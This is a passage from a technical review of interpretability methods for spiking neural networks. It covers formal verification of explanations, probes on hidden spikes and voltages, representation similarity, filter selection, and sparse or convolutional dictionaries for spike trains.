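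Every extra time step adds a variable and an equation for each neuron. A network with 784 input pixels and 32 hidden neurons needs 13,056 variables for 16 steps, before counting the output layer. Each pixel can also spike or not at each step, so every extra step multiplies the number of possible inputs by 2^784. Kar and colleagues avoided temporal codes because these need more steps for good accuracy.

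They also explain the output at one step using only the input at that step. Their equations include the voltage left from earlier steps as a number, but don't identify which spikes produced it.

The toy neuron shows what this omits. Suppose c fires alone at step 1 and a fires alone at step 2, which makes the neuron fire. If the analyst takes the leftover voltage of 1 as given, the explanation is "a fired at step 2". If the analyst instead lets the inputs at both steps vary, the explanation becomes "c fired at step 1, a and b were silent at step 1, and a fired at step 2". The explanation must include the silences because a second spike at step 1 would have made the neuron fire early and reset, leaving too little voltage at step 2. Only the longer explanation shows that the neuron depended on the timing of its inputs.

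Searching all 16 steps would take 12,544 solver calls instead of 784. Kar and colleagues write that the linear growth in calls guarantees scalability with the number of inputs, but the total time also depends on how hard each call is. Sälzer and Lange (2021) prove in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that a closely related question is NP-hard even for conventional networks with one layer. Each spoken-digit recording has 350,000 possible spikes, so the search would take about two and a half days even if every call were as quick as in the 32-neuron, three-digit network.

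### How far formal verification scales

Other researchers have used solvers to prove that a spiking network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. This is closely related to checking an explanation, since both require determining whether any permitted change to the input alters the output. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the approach on MNIST and Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements.

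Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, found that verification quickly becomes impractical as the number of time steps grows. On rate-coded MNIST with 20 hidden neurons and seven or more steps, the solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample in nearly three days. They then switched to a temporal code in which each input neuron fires exactly once. With 20 hidden neurons and five steps, the solver took an average of 4.7 hours to prove that an image's classification was robust.

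Seong and colleagues saved far more time by dropping the solver and running the network on every permitted version of the image, which took 0.17 seconds for the same network. This also worked with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps. Checking every way to move one input spike by one step took about 5 seconds, and checking every way to move spikes by a total of two steps took 29 minutes.

Those changes are tiny, and the number of versions to check grows quickly with larger changes. An image with 784 input spikes has at most about 1,600 versions with one spike moved by one step, about 1.2 million with a total movement of two steps, and over 600 million with three. At the same speed, checking the three-step versions would take more than a week.

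The comparison also doesn't show that temporal codes are much easier to verify. A rate-coded image with five steps has only 3,920 possible single-spike changes, so direct search should be fast there too, but Seong and colleagues report it only for the temporal code. Direct search can't replace the solver in finding abductive explanations, because freeing 600 pixels at even a single step allows 2^600 inputs.

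Leaky neurons that fire at random are even harder to verify. In *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) use a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, to calculate the probability of events such as a neuron never firing again. In the version without a rest period after each spike, a single neuron had 6 reachable states and a chain of four had 6,917. Rounding the weights to seven levels cut the chain's total to 88. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that the tool can handle about four neurons in its most detailed version and more than ten in its simplest.

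Rounding weakens the proof, however. A neuron with a threshold of 80 and an input of weight 80 fires after one spike, but the rounded version has a threshold of 3 and a weight of 2, so the same spike does not make it fire. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements occur only within a limited range around the threshold. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, handle larger circuits differently, by giving each small group of neurons a contract that specifies how the group must behave if its inputs meet certain assumptions.

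Methods for proving explanations correct are much further along for conventional networks than for spiking ones. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, computed partial explanations for an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLU units. Their verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on each unit's value. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. If it runs out of time on a pixel, they label that pixel "unknown".

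Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted bounds to spiking networks in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* and used them to train networks that resist altered inputs. But if a neuron's threshold is 1 and its voltage is only known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the neuron may or may not fire and reset. The bounds must allow for both cases at the next step, so they will probably loosen as time steps accumulate.

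### What a proof over pixels tells the reader

An abductive explanation's guarantee holds for every possible setting of the freed pixels, including random static that doesn't look like a digit. This makes the guarantee very strong, but it also helps explain why the explanations are so long. In the 128-neuron network, they contain 56 per cent of the image's pixels on average. A list of 437 pixels, some on and some off, is hard to turn into a statement such as "the network looks for a closed loop at the top".

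One remedy is to guarantee the output only for inputs close to the original, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) does for conventional networks. For spikes, "close" could mean a few added or missing spikes, or small timing shifts like those Seong and colleagues tested. The explanation would usually be shorter, but the guarantee would be weaker.

The counterexamples may be more useful than the pixel list. In De Palma and colleagues' MNIST example, the standard explanation covered too much of the image to be meaningful, while the few pixels with known counterexamples pointed to a recognisable change in the digit. The search that Kar and colleagues use also produces a counterexample each time it puts a pixel back, so an analyst could display these with little extra work.

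The proof applies to the spikes at one time step rather than to the photograph they encode. With a random rate code, the same photograph produces different spikes on every run, so an explanation from one run may not apply to the next. The explanation also covers which output neurons fired at that step, which can differ from the network's final answer after 16 steps.

A proof over pixels also doesn't show how the hidden layer works. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input have the same abductive explanations, even if one has 8 hidden neurons and the other has 128. But Kar and colleagues note that their method can also be applied to intermediate features, and their equations describe the hidden neurons, so an analyst could ask which hidden spikes guarantee the output. With 8 hidden neurons, this would take 8 solver calls, and the answer might be "neurons 2 and 5 fired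 and neuron 7 was silent". To interpret that answer, the analyst would still need to find out what makes those three neurons fire.

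## What can be read from hidden spikes and voltages?

A probe predicts a variable, such as which word was spoken, from a hidden layer's activity. In a spiking layer, the analyst first has to turn the spikes or voltages into a vector, and the probe can't recover any variable that this step discards.

### Choosing the probe's input

For a layer of 128 neurons running for 500 time steps, the main options are:

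| Input to the probe | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spike counts | 128 whole numbers | all timing |
| Binary vector at one step | 128 bits | every other step |
| Binary vectors at all steps | 64,000 bits | no spikes, but all voltages |
| Filtered spike trains at one step | 128 numbers | most of the distant past |
| First-spike times | 128 times | every later spike |
| Membrane potentials at one step | 128 numbers | input that has leaked away or that a reset erased |

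A linear probe trained to distinguish 20 words from the full binary spike record needs 1.28 million weights, enough to memorise a small dataset. First-spike times are compact, but the analyst has to assign an arbitrary value to neurons that never fire.

A filtered spike train is a compromise. Each neuron gets a trace r that rises by 1 with every spike and decays in between:

r[t] = λr[t−1] + S[t]

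Suppose neuron A fires at step 2 and neuron B at step 8 for one word, and the two times are swapped for another word. Both words give the spike counts (1, 1), so a count probe must give the same answer for both. With λ = 0.9, the traces of A and B at step 10 are 0.43 and 0.81 for the first word, and 0.81 and 0.43 for the second. A linear probe on the traces can therefore tell the words apart by checking which trace is larger.

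The analyst also has to choose λ and when to read the traces. By step 60, the same traces have shrunk to about 0.002 and 0.004, which a little noise would hide. With λ = 1, nothing decays and the trace is a spike count again. Reading the traces at several steps, or using both a fast and a slow filter, reduces the risk of missing the variable.

Synchrony is harder to detect with a linear probe, even when a single neuron in the next layer can detect it. Suppose A and B each fire once, at step 3 or step 7, and the variable is whether they fire together. Each neuron fires equally often at each step in both classes, so no weighted sum of their spikes can classify all four patterns correctly, even with the full binary record. The pair detector described earlier, a leaky neuron with an input weight of 0.6 from each neuron, can do so because it fires when the spikes coincide but not when they are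 four steps apart. This limitation of linear probes matters for speech, where Yu, Sun and Goodman found that networks relied mainly on timing between neurons. The analyst can use a nonlinear probe, add coincidence counts to the probe's input, or probe the next layer instead.

Some spiking networks are designed so that the signals they represent can be read out linearly. In *Nonlinear computations in spiking neural networks through multiplicative synapses* (2020), the network represents a signal as a weighted sum of filtered spike trains, and each spike adds a fixed vector to the estimate. The weights between neurons are derived from this rule. Surrogate-gradient training does not guarantee that a network's signals can be read out this way.

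### What decoders have found

The most useful experiment on bin width comes from a computational neuroscience paper, *Temporal resolution of spike coding in feedforward networks* (Mobille, Sikandar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained three-layer spiking networks to reproduce a time-varying signal. The input and output layers had 100 neurons each, and the hidden layer had 10 to 1,000. They then trained a separate recurrent network to reconstruct the signal from one layer's spikes in a sliding 50-millisecond window, divided into bins of 1 to 50 milliseconds. With 50-millisecond bins, this decoder received only one spike count per neuron.

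For a signal combining 4 Hz and 20 Hz waves, widening the bins from 5 to 50 milliseconds lowered R², the share of the signal's variation that the decoder recovered, by only 0.078 in the 1,000-neuron layer. R² fell much further in the 10-neuron layer because the decoder lost the 20 Hz wave, though it still recovered the 4 Hz wave. Spike counts may therefore be good enough for a wide layer but poor for a narrow one in the same network. The training objective gave equal weight to a count readout and a timing readout, so training favored using both codes, which may not be true for an ordinary classifier.

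Mobille and colleagues point out that the information a decoder recovers is a lower bound on what the spikes contain. A probe may fail because the variable is absent, or because the probe has the wrong input or is too simple.

A second experiment used a probe to compare two ways of turning speech into spikes. *Adaptive Speech-to-Spike Encoding for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) froze a trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to its output spikes. The classifier reached 71.63 per cent with a learned encoder and 63.72 per cent with a fixed one, so training made the classes easier to separate. These scores don't show whether spike counts or spike timing made the difference.

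*Rare Events, Real Signals* measured class information without training a probe. For each neuron in its image network, it computed the mutual information between the class and the neuron's spike count, which ranged from 0 to 4. This measures how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the count, and it was higher for neurons in deeper layers. The study also trained classifiers to predict whether a neuron would fire, using the activity of its correlated group in the previous layer. Knowing which neurons in the group had fired added little to knowing how many had.

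Voltages are finer-grained than spikes. *Time to Spike?* (2025) notes that an output computed from spikes over T steps is often limited to a grid from 0 to T, whereas a voltage can fall between the grid points. In *Random Feature Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), classifying from the output layer's spikes beat chance but did significantly worse than classifying from its voltages. The network had been trained for the voltage readout, which probably explains part of the gap. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) matches the readout to the code: spike counts for rate codes, summed voltages for latency codes, and final voltages for codes that rely on late spikes. All three papers deal with output layers, but the same considerations apply when choosing the input for a hidden-layer probe.

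Anyone who probes voltages also needs to know whether the software records them before or after the reset. After a hard reset, neurons that reached 1.1 and 1.9 are both at zero. *Test-Time Adaptation of Spiking Neural Networks for Intracortical Neural Decoding* (2026) switched to a soft reset for this reason. Its network predicts hand movements from brain recordings. It adapts to new sessions by aligning its voltage distributions, and a hard reset makes those distributions less informative.

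Few studies analyze voltages inside trained networks. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) compared the voltages produced by inputs from a class with those produced by all other inputs. In one network, the two distributions moved apart sharply early in training, and most of the improvement in accuracy came later.

### Do spiking and ordinary networks represent images alike?

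If a spiking layer represents its inputs much as an ordinary layer does, findings about one may help explain the other. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests for this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers without matching up their neurons.

The method runs the same images through both networks. For each layer, it makes a table of the similarity between every pair of images, where similarity is the dot product of their activity vectors. Call the two tables K and L. Then

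CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far two tables vary together after centring. A score of 1 means that the layers find the same images alike, and 0 means that their tables are unrelated.

For the spiking network, Li and colleagues joined the activity from all time steps into one long vector, which makes the comparison sensitive to exact timing. If one image makes a neuron fire at steps 1 and 3 and another makes it fire at steps 2 and 4, the neuron contributes 0 to their similarity. With spike counts, it would contribute 4. An analyst could compute CKA both ways, and a large difference would show that timing affects the result.

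The networks were ResNets, image classifiers with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with four time steps, most layers of a 20-layer spiking ResNet scored above 0.5 against their ordinary counterparts, and some came close to 1. Making the network eight times wider raised almost every layer above 0.8. Making it deeper lowered the scores, and many pairs of layers in the 164-layer networks scored below 0.2.

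Residual connections account for much of the similarity. Within a block, the score fell after each convolution and each layer of spiking neurons, then returned almost to 1 where the residual connection rejoined the main path. Comparing only block outputs would therefore overstate how similar the spikes are. Spiking networks also depended more on these connections. Without them, a 56-layer spiking network's accuracy fell from 91.94 to 33.61 per cent, while the ordinary network's fell from 92.98 to 89.62 per cent.

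Training with 4 to 128 time steps produced nearly the same CKA scores. Li and colleagues also compared the steps with one another inside the spiking network. Activity in the first of three stages was almost identical at every step, while in the last block the similarity between steps was around 0.5. Running the first stage for one step instead of four reduced accuracy from 89.67 to 88.81 per cent, and doing the same to the last stage reduced it to 87.41 per cent. For this network, probing the first stage at any one step would probably be enough, but an analyst should check several steps in the last stage.

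The match was weaker on event data. For CIFAR10-DVS, similarity fell from 0.9 in the early layers to 0.5 in the deep ones. The spiking network received ten frames and the ordinary network received one merged frame, which may explain part of this. *Efficient ANN-Guided Distillation* (2025) later found that, on photographs, a spiking network's firing rates became more like an ordinary network's features during training. But the ordinary network guided that training, so the agreement is less surprising than it would be between independently trained networks.

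A high CKA score between two layers doesn't justify applying a description of one layer's neurons to the other. Suppose one layer has a neuron for "striped" and another for "four-legged", while a second layer has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. After rescaling, the second layer's activity is a rotation of the first's. Rotation doesn't change which images are similar, so the layers have a CKA of exactly 1. A linear probe could find stripes in either layer, but a description of the first layer's neurons would be wrong for the second.

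### SVEBI: finding the filters that predict a class

De Laet and colleagues designed SVEBI to find the individual filters that matter for each class. It adapts an earlier method for conventional image networks and has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and average each filter's spikes over time. Each filter then gets one response value per image.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's answers from these responses, with a limit on the total size of the weights for each class. This is a lasso fit, and the limit pushes most weights to zero. The filters that keep a weight are the "relevant" ones.
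3. To see what a relevant filter detects, take the 100 images that excite it most, crop each around the point of strongest response, and average the crops.
4. To explain one prediction, add up the time-averaged maps of the relevant filters for the predicted class and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The second step finds the weights W that minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with the absolute weights for each class adding up to at most μ. X holds the responses and L the classes that the network predicted. Using predictions instead of true labels is sensible because the fit then describes the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. A known weakness of lasso is that it may keep only one of two filters that respond almost identically, so a filter missing from the list isn't necessarily unimportant.

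The larger test network, a spiking version of the 19-layer image network VGG19, classified 50 kinds of animal with 89.83 per cent accuracy. With μ = 20, SVEBI found 392 relevant filters, 318 of them in the last of the 16 convolutional layers. The averaged crops showed fur patterns for tigers, zebras and leopards, and a horned head for the ox. Some showed the animal's usual surroundings. For one dolphin photograph, the heatmaps from the first two layers highlighted the water, while the final layer's heatmap highlighted the dolphin.

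#### Did the selected filters matter?

De Laet and colleagues set the output of each class's relevant filters to zero and measured accuracy on that class. As a baseline, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen filters. Silencing the relevant filters lowered accuracy substantially more for every μ from 1 to 50, both in this network and in a small one that classifies handwritten digits.

This is stronger evidence than a good linear fit, because it comes from changing the network's activity and observing the result. But the baseline may be too easy to beat. The last layer of a standard VGG19 has only 512 of the network's 5,504 convolutional filters (9 per cent), but it contained 81 per cent of the relevant filters. If the random filters came from the whole network, the comparison mixes the effect of relevance with that of being in the last layer. Drawing the random filters from the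 same layers as the relevant ones would separate the two effects.

The heatmap comparison used insertion and deletion, with SNN-Grad2D and SNN-IG2D as baselines. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

| Test | SVEBI | SNN-Grad2D | SNN-IG2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, digits | 0.846 | 0.820 | 0.781 |
| Insertion, animals | 0.758 | 0.275 | 0.359 |
| Deletion, digits | 0.352 | 0.329 | 0.168 |
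| Deletion, animals | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.128 |

SVEBI won both insertion tests, by a wide margin on animals, and SNN-IG2D won both deletion tests. De Laet and colleagues give a plausible reason. SVEBI's maps are smooth, so insertion restores whole patches of the animal, while SNN-IG2D's gradient maps scatter important pixels across the image. The animal insertion test starts from a blurred image, and scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background are unlike anything in the training data. Deletion favours scattered maps because removing the pixels they mark damages many parts of the image at once. The scores therefore depend partly on a map's texture and don't establish that SVEBI finds the more important pixels.

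#### What the time average discards

Averaging removes the order of spikes, the intervals between them and their synchrony. If a filter fires once for zebras, at step 2, and once for horses, at step 20, its average response is the same for both. Selecting it would not improve the lasso fit, even if the next layer depends on the difference in timing. The heatmap also omits this timing information, because it adds up the same averages.

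Spikes with the same average over time can also have different effects, because these networks take their answer from final voltages, and late spikes count more if those voltages leak. De Laet and colleagues suggest weighting the time steps. Another simple change would be to give the lasso fit several values per filter, such as one for each block of five steps. The 25-step animal network would then have five candidates per filter, and the fit could select "filter 12, early" and ignore "filter 12, late".

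### Searching for the stimulus that excites a neuron most

SVEBI searches existing images for a filter's preferred input, whereas activation maximisation creates a new image. For conventional networks, researchers usually do this by following the gradient of a neuron's activity with respect to the image, but a spiking neuron would require a surrogate gradient. Neuroscientists can't compute this gradient for a living neuron, so they have searched by trial and error instead. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) describes XDream, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the most effective images. XDream produced strong stimuli for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

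*Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks* (Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to artificial spiking neurons. A generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a small colour picture. Each number can take 64 values, so there are about 10²³¹ possible lists. The search stores a probability distribution over these lists in a compressed form called a tensor train. It draws a few candidates, shows their pictures to the network, counts the target neuron's spikes, and shifts the distribution towards the candidates that produced the most. The method matched the best standard method tried or beat it by 10 to 20 per cent, and was three to five times faster.

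They applied it to 576 neurons in a spiking ResNet18 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs with 86 per cent accuracy. A neuron counted as selective for a class if it met three conditions:

- three versions of the search produced pictures that the network put in the same class
- the network gave that class a probability of at least 75 per cent
- the neuron fired at 75 per cent or more of its maximum

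Most of the selective neurons were in the final layers, but some appeared as early as the third spiking layer, including one that responded most to pink horses. About 40 per cent of the neurons in the last layer changed their preferred class during training. One of these switched between birds and ships, apparently because it responded to long diagonal shapes on a blue or green background.

That neuron shows why class labels can mislead. "Diagonal shape on blue" describes it better than "bird" or "ship", but the selectivity test allows only class names. The generator adds to the problem because it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tends to produce images of CIFAR-10 objects. The pink-horse neuron might respond just as strongly to a plain pink patch, which an analyst could test by showing it one. Pospelov and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the generator.

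The search also maximises a spike count, so it can't reveal a preference for timing. The pair detector from earlier fires when two input spikes arrive within three steps of each other. It fires most, at every second step, when its input is an unbroken stream of spikes. An analyst who saw only that stimulus would conclude that the neuron responds to strong input and would miss the three-step limit. To find that limit, the search would have to vary the timing of a fixed number of input spikes.

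### Readable does not mean used

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also stresses, a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on the variable it decodes. A network that recognises words may carry the speaker's identity through several layers simply because nothing removed it.

Several checks narrow the possibilities:

- **Shuffled labels.** Train the same probe on randomly reassigned labels. If it still fits its training data well, it has enough capacity to memorise, and only its accuracy on new recordings means anything.
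- **An untrained copy.** Probe a network with the same design and random weights, and also the raw input. If the variable is equally readable there, training did not put it in the layer.
- **Shuffled times.** Keep each hidden neuron's spike count, randomise its spike times, and train a new probe. The loss in accuracy shows how much of the readable information was in the timing.
- **Removal.** Take the information out of the layer, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the answers change. Only this check tests use.

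In *Rare Events, Real Signals*, the number of correlations alone would have been poor evidence of learning, which shows why a comparison with scrambled weights is worthwhile. The paper calculated correlations between neurons in neighbouring layers and compared them with correlations from randomly shifted spike trains. About 7 to 14 per cent of pairs were significantly correlated, depending on the layer. When the weights within each layer were randomly rearranged, the share of correlated pairs in early and middle layers stayed much the same, but the orderly relation between a group's joint firing and the response of the next neuron disappeared.

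In a transformer, an analyst can remove information by subtracting the direction that a probe found. Subtracting a direction from a binary spike vector, however, leaves values such as 0.7 or −0.2, which no neuron in the network sends. Silencing whole filters, as De Laet and colleagues did, keeps the activity binary but also removes everything else those filters carry. Replacing spikes and voltages with those from another run is more precise, though it has its own difficulties.

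### Information that is still below threshold

A membrane potential can hold information that the neuron has not yet passed on. In the first section's example, one copy of a neuron received input spikes at steps 1 and 7, and the other only at step 7. Neither had fired by step 10, but their voltages were 0.67 and 0.44, a difference that a probe could easily detect.

This difference matters only if later input makes one copy fire and not the other. The next input spike does this only if it arrives between steps 11 and 14. If it comes later, both copies stay silent and the difference continues to leak away. At the last step of a run there is no later input, so if a hidden neuron is below threshold then, its exact voltage can't have affected the network's answer. A probe that reads the class from hidden voltages at the final step may therefore be reading information that the network couldn't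 use.

Ordinary membrane potentials also decay quickly. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, less than 0.01 per cent of a voltage remains after 200 milliseconds. Some networks have a slower hidden variable. In *Spike frequency adaptation supports network computations on temporally dispersed information*, Salaj, Subramoney and colleagues (2021) used neurons whose threshold rises after each spike and then slowly returns to normal. They trained 500 of these neurons to store a 20-bit pattern on one command and reproduce it on another, 200 to 1,600 milliseconds later, while ignoring other patterns in between.

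The network reproduced the patterns with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet the stored pattern could not be decoded from the spikes fired during the delay. An analyst who had probed only those spikes would have concluded that the network had lost the pattern. It was stored in the neurons' firing thresholds. Neurons that fired strongly during storage became harder to excite, so they fired less during recall. For the same reason, a classifier that Salaj and colleagues trained on activity during storage failed during recall, and one trained on recall failed during storage, even though the information was present both times.

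The threshold's variable part is a filtered copy of the neuron's own spikes, with a time constant of 800 milliseconds in this network. A probe on spike trains filtered with the same time constant could therefore have found the memory during the delay, if the recording went back to the storage command. A voltage below threshold depends instead on the spikes a neuron receives, so reconstructing it requires the previous layer's spikes and the weights.

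Three probes can measure how much information about a variable a layer holds at step t but has not yet sent in its spikes. The first predicts the variable from the layer's voltages at that step, and the second predicts it from all the spikes the layer has sent so far. If the first is more accurate, the voltages contain information that the second could not extract from the spikes. The third predicts the variable from the spikes the layer sends over the next few steps. If it succeeds and a probe on the new input alone fails, the neurons have passed the information on. If the variable never becomes readable in those spikes, the information probably leaked away or was erased by a reset.

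## Can sparse autoencoders and feature dictionaries handle spike trains?

A probe can only find variables that the analyst has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from the activity itself, without labels. The analyst then works out what each feature means. No published study appears to have trained an SAE on the hidden activity of an artificial spiking network, so the evidence comes from the mathematics of the method, recordings of living neurons, and SAEs trained on other networks that process sequences.

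### What the objective assumes

Training an SAE minimises the objective given earlier,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activity vector x. Each dictionary entry, or atom, is one column of the decoder matrix, and h lists how much of each atom is present. Atoms normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could escape the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the atoms. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If x is exactly one atom, the best value of h is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of h.

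The objective assumes that features add up, but spikes don't. Suppose one feature makes neurons 1 and 2 fire, and another makes neurons 2 and 3 fire. When both are present, neuron 2 still fires only one spike, so the activity is (1, 1, 1), while the sum of the features is (1, 2, 1). Even without the sparsity penalty, the best fit gives each feature a strength of two-thirds, although both are fully present. It rebuilds the activity as (0.67, 1.33, 0.67), and none of these is a possible spike value.

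Squared error is also a poor loss for spike trains. If the reconstruction puts a spike one step late, the error is 2, one for the missing spike and one for the extra. Leaving the spike out gives an error of only 1, so training favours omitting a spike over placing it one step late. Neuroscientists often avoid this by filtering both spike trains with a decaying exponential before comparing them. With a decay factor of 0.9 per step, the error is 1.05 for a spike one step late, 5.26 for a missing spike, and about 10.5 for a spike a hundred steps late.

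SAEs normally make a third assumption, that each moment can be treated as a separate training example. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that features at one moment are independent of those at the next, and that the number of active features stays roughly constant. Spoken words break the assumption of a constant number, since a hidden layer may produce almost no spikes at the start of a recording and many in the middle. A TopK SAE with k set to 20 could use 20 features to describe a time step with two spikes.

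An SAE treats each feature as a fixed direction in activity space. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the functions these networks compute on spike trains have no additive or linear structure. Directions are still meaningful for the next layer's input, if not its output, because a spiking neuron adds up its weighted inputs before applying the threshold.

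### Choosing the vector

The table compares five possible inputs to an SAE, for a layer of 128 neurons running for 500 steps. A trace is the filtered spike train described earlier, which rises by 1 with each spike and then decays.

| SAE input | Vector length | What it loses | Putting the reconstruction back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike counts | 128 | all timing | the analyst has to invent spike times |
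| Spikes at one step | 128 | every link between steps | fractions have to become spikes |
| Flattened recording | 64,000 | the link between copies of a pattern at different times | fractions have to become spikes |
| Membrane potentials at one step | 128 | which spikes produced the voltage, and anything a hard reset erased | small errors can add or remove spikes |
| Traces at one step | 128 | the exact times of older spikes | can set the next layer's voltage directly |

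Methods that require one vector per input usually use spike counts. *Spiking Neural Networks for fMRI-Based Visual Semantic Decoding* (2026), for example, compares four kinds of spiking neuron in the same image network, but averages their features over time before trying to predict them from brain scans. This averaging removes any difference between the neuron types that lies only in spike timing. Using counts also leaves little training data, because each recording yields one vector instead of 500.

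Flattening keeps every spike but makes the dictionary much larger. With four atoms per vector entry, an SAE trained on spike counts has about 131,000 encoder and decoder weights, while one trained on flattened recordings has about 33 billion.

Membrane potentials seem the most natural input because they are continuous, but an SAE could reconstruct them with very low squared error and still change the layer's spikes. This is because squared error ignores the threshold. If the threshold is 1, reconstructing a voltage of 0.98 as 1.01 creates a spike but adds only 0.0009 to the error. Reconstructing 0.2 as 0.5 adds a hundred times as much error and creates no spike at that step.

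Traces have a better justification. Let r[t] be the vector of traces, with a decay factor equal to the leak factor β of the next layer. A neuron in that layer with weights w and a soft reset then has the voltage

U[t] = w · r[t] − θq[t−1]

where q is the trace of its own spikes. Apart from the neuron's own resets, its voltage is a linear function of the traces, so a direction in trace space has a fixed effect on it. This fails for a hard reset, and networks with synaptic currents or delays need a filter that matches them.

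### One pattern at 200 different times

Suppose neuron A fires, B fires two time steps later, and C fires five time steps after A. This pattern, or motif, can start at any of the first 200 steps in a 205-step window.

When a window is flattened into a vector, the motif's three spikes land in different entries for each start time. The copies starting at steps 1 and 2 have no nonzero entries in common, so their dot product is zero, as it would be for two unrelated motifs. The SAE therefore needs about 200 atoms to cover every start time, which amounts to 5.2 million numbers with 128 neurons. If 10,000 recordings each contain the motif once, at a random time, there are only about 50 examples for training each atom. The analyst then has to notice that 200 separate features represent the same motif.

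A convolutional dictionary stores the motif once, as a kernel h that is six steps long and contains 768 numbers. A separate code x lists when the motif occurs:

(h ∗ x)[t] = Σₛ h[s] x[t−s]

If the motif starts at step 40, the code has a nonzero entry at step 40 and zeros elsewhere. All 10,000 examples now train the same kernel. The code still records the start time, which is useful because a network may respond differently to early and late copies, especially if it reads its answer from a final voltage.

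Convolution handles shifts in time but not changes in speed. If someone speaks 20 per cent more slowly, C may arrive six steps after A instead of five, and the kernel no longer fits exactly. Wider time bins or a second kernel would help.

Traces are a partial solution that needs less computation. With a decay factor of 0.9, the traces of A, B and C when the motif ends are 0.59, 0.73 and 1, regardless of when it started, so a single atom can represent them. However, A's trace would be almost the same if A had fired twice, 11 and 12 steps earlier, instead of once, 5 steps earlier, so the atom would also respond to some other patterns.

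### DUNL, a convolutional dictionary for spikes

Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, built a convolutional sparse autoencoder for recordings of living neurons. They call it deconvolutional unrolled neural learning, or DUNL. It assumes that a neuron's activity consists of a few recurring responses, each with its own shape, that occur at scattered times and with varying strength:

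μ = g(Σₖ hₖ ∗ xₖ + a)

Here hₖ is the shape of the k-th response, xₖ gives its times and strengths, and a is the neuron's baseline activity. The function g converts the sum into μ, a firing rate or probability. DUNL models binned spike counts with either a binomial distribution, where g is a sigmoid, or a Poisson distribution, where g is an exponential. For continuous signals, it uses a Gaussian distribution and leaves the sum unchanged.

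Suppose the sigmoid version has a baseline of −3 and a kernel of (0.8, 0.6), and an event of strength 5 occurs. The chance of a spike rises from 5 per cent to 73 per cent at the first step and 50 per cent at the second. If two such events coincide, the chance at the first step is 99 per cent. The events add up inside the sigmoid, so the prediction never exceeds one spike, which solves the problem of features that share a neuron.

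Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed spikes plus a penalty on the codes and, optionally, a penalty that keeps the kernels smooth. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes much more than squared error does. If a spike occurs where the model gave it a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The squared errors are much closer, at 0.998 and 0.81.

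The encoder also differs from that of an ordinary SAE, which computes h with one matrix multiplication. DUNL starts with an empty code and repeats four steps:

1. Use the current code to predict the activity.
2. Subtract the prediction from the observed spikes.
3. Slide each kernel along what is left, and increase the code wherever the kernel matches.
4. Lower every entry by a small amount and set negative entries to zero.

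In symbols, one round is xₖ ← ReLU(xₖ + α hₖ ⋆ (y − ŷ) − b), where y is the observed activity, ŷ the prediction, α the step size, b the small reduction, and ⋆ the sliding comparison. This version is for codes that can't be negative. "Unrolled" means each round becomes one layer of a neural network. Every layer uses the same kernels as the decoder, so training the network improves the kernels directly. Repeating the rounds matters when responses overlap, because once one kernel accounts for some spikes, the others have less left to match.

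#### What it found in animals

The main demonstration used 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of different sizes, sometimes after an odour cue. Tolooshams and colleagues gave DUNL the times of the cues and rewards, but not the reward sizes, and set it to learn one cue kernel and two reward kernels. The first reward response barely changed in strength with reward size, while the second was stronger for larger rewards. The team interprets the first as salience, a signal that something noticeable has happened, and the second as value.

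The second response also tracked reward size better than the neuron's average firing rate over 600 milliseconds did. The advantage was clear for unexpected rewards and marginal for expected ones (p = 0.050). The separation persisted with less than 8 per cent of the data. It was less clear in calcium recordings, a slower and indirect measure of activity, from another 56 dopamine neurons. The codes outperformed a simple time average in those recordings only when the team added all the reward responses together.

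In another experiment, DUNL had to find the event times itself. A device moved rats' whiskers 16 times in two seconds while electrodes recorded neurons in the thalamus. DUNL could detect up to 18 events. When limited to 16 events, it explained 16 per cent of the variation in spike counts over 5-millisecond bins. A standard regression that was given the true event times explained 11 per cent, or 15 per cent when the response could vary in strength.

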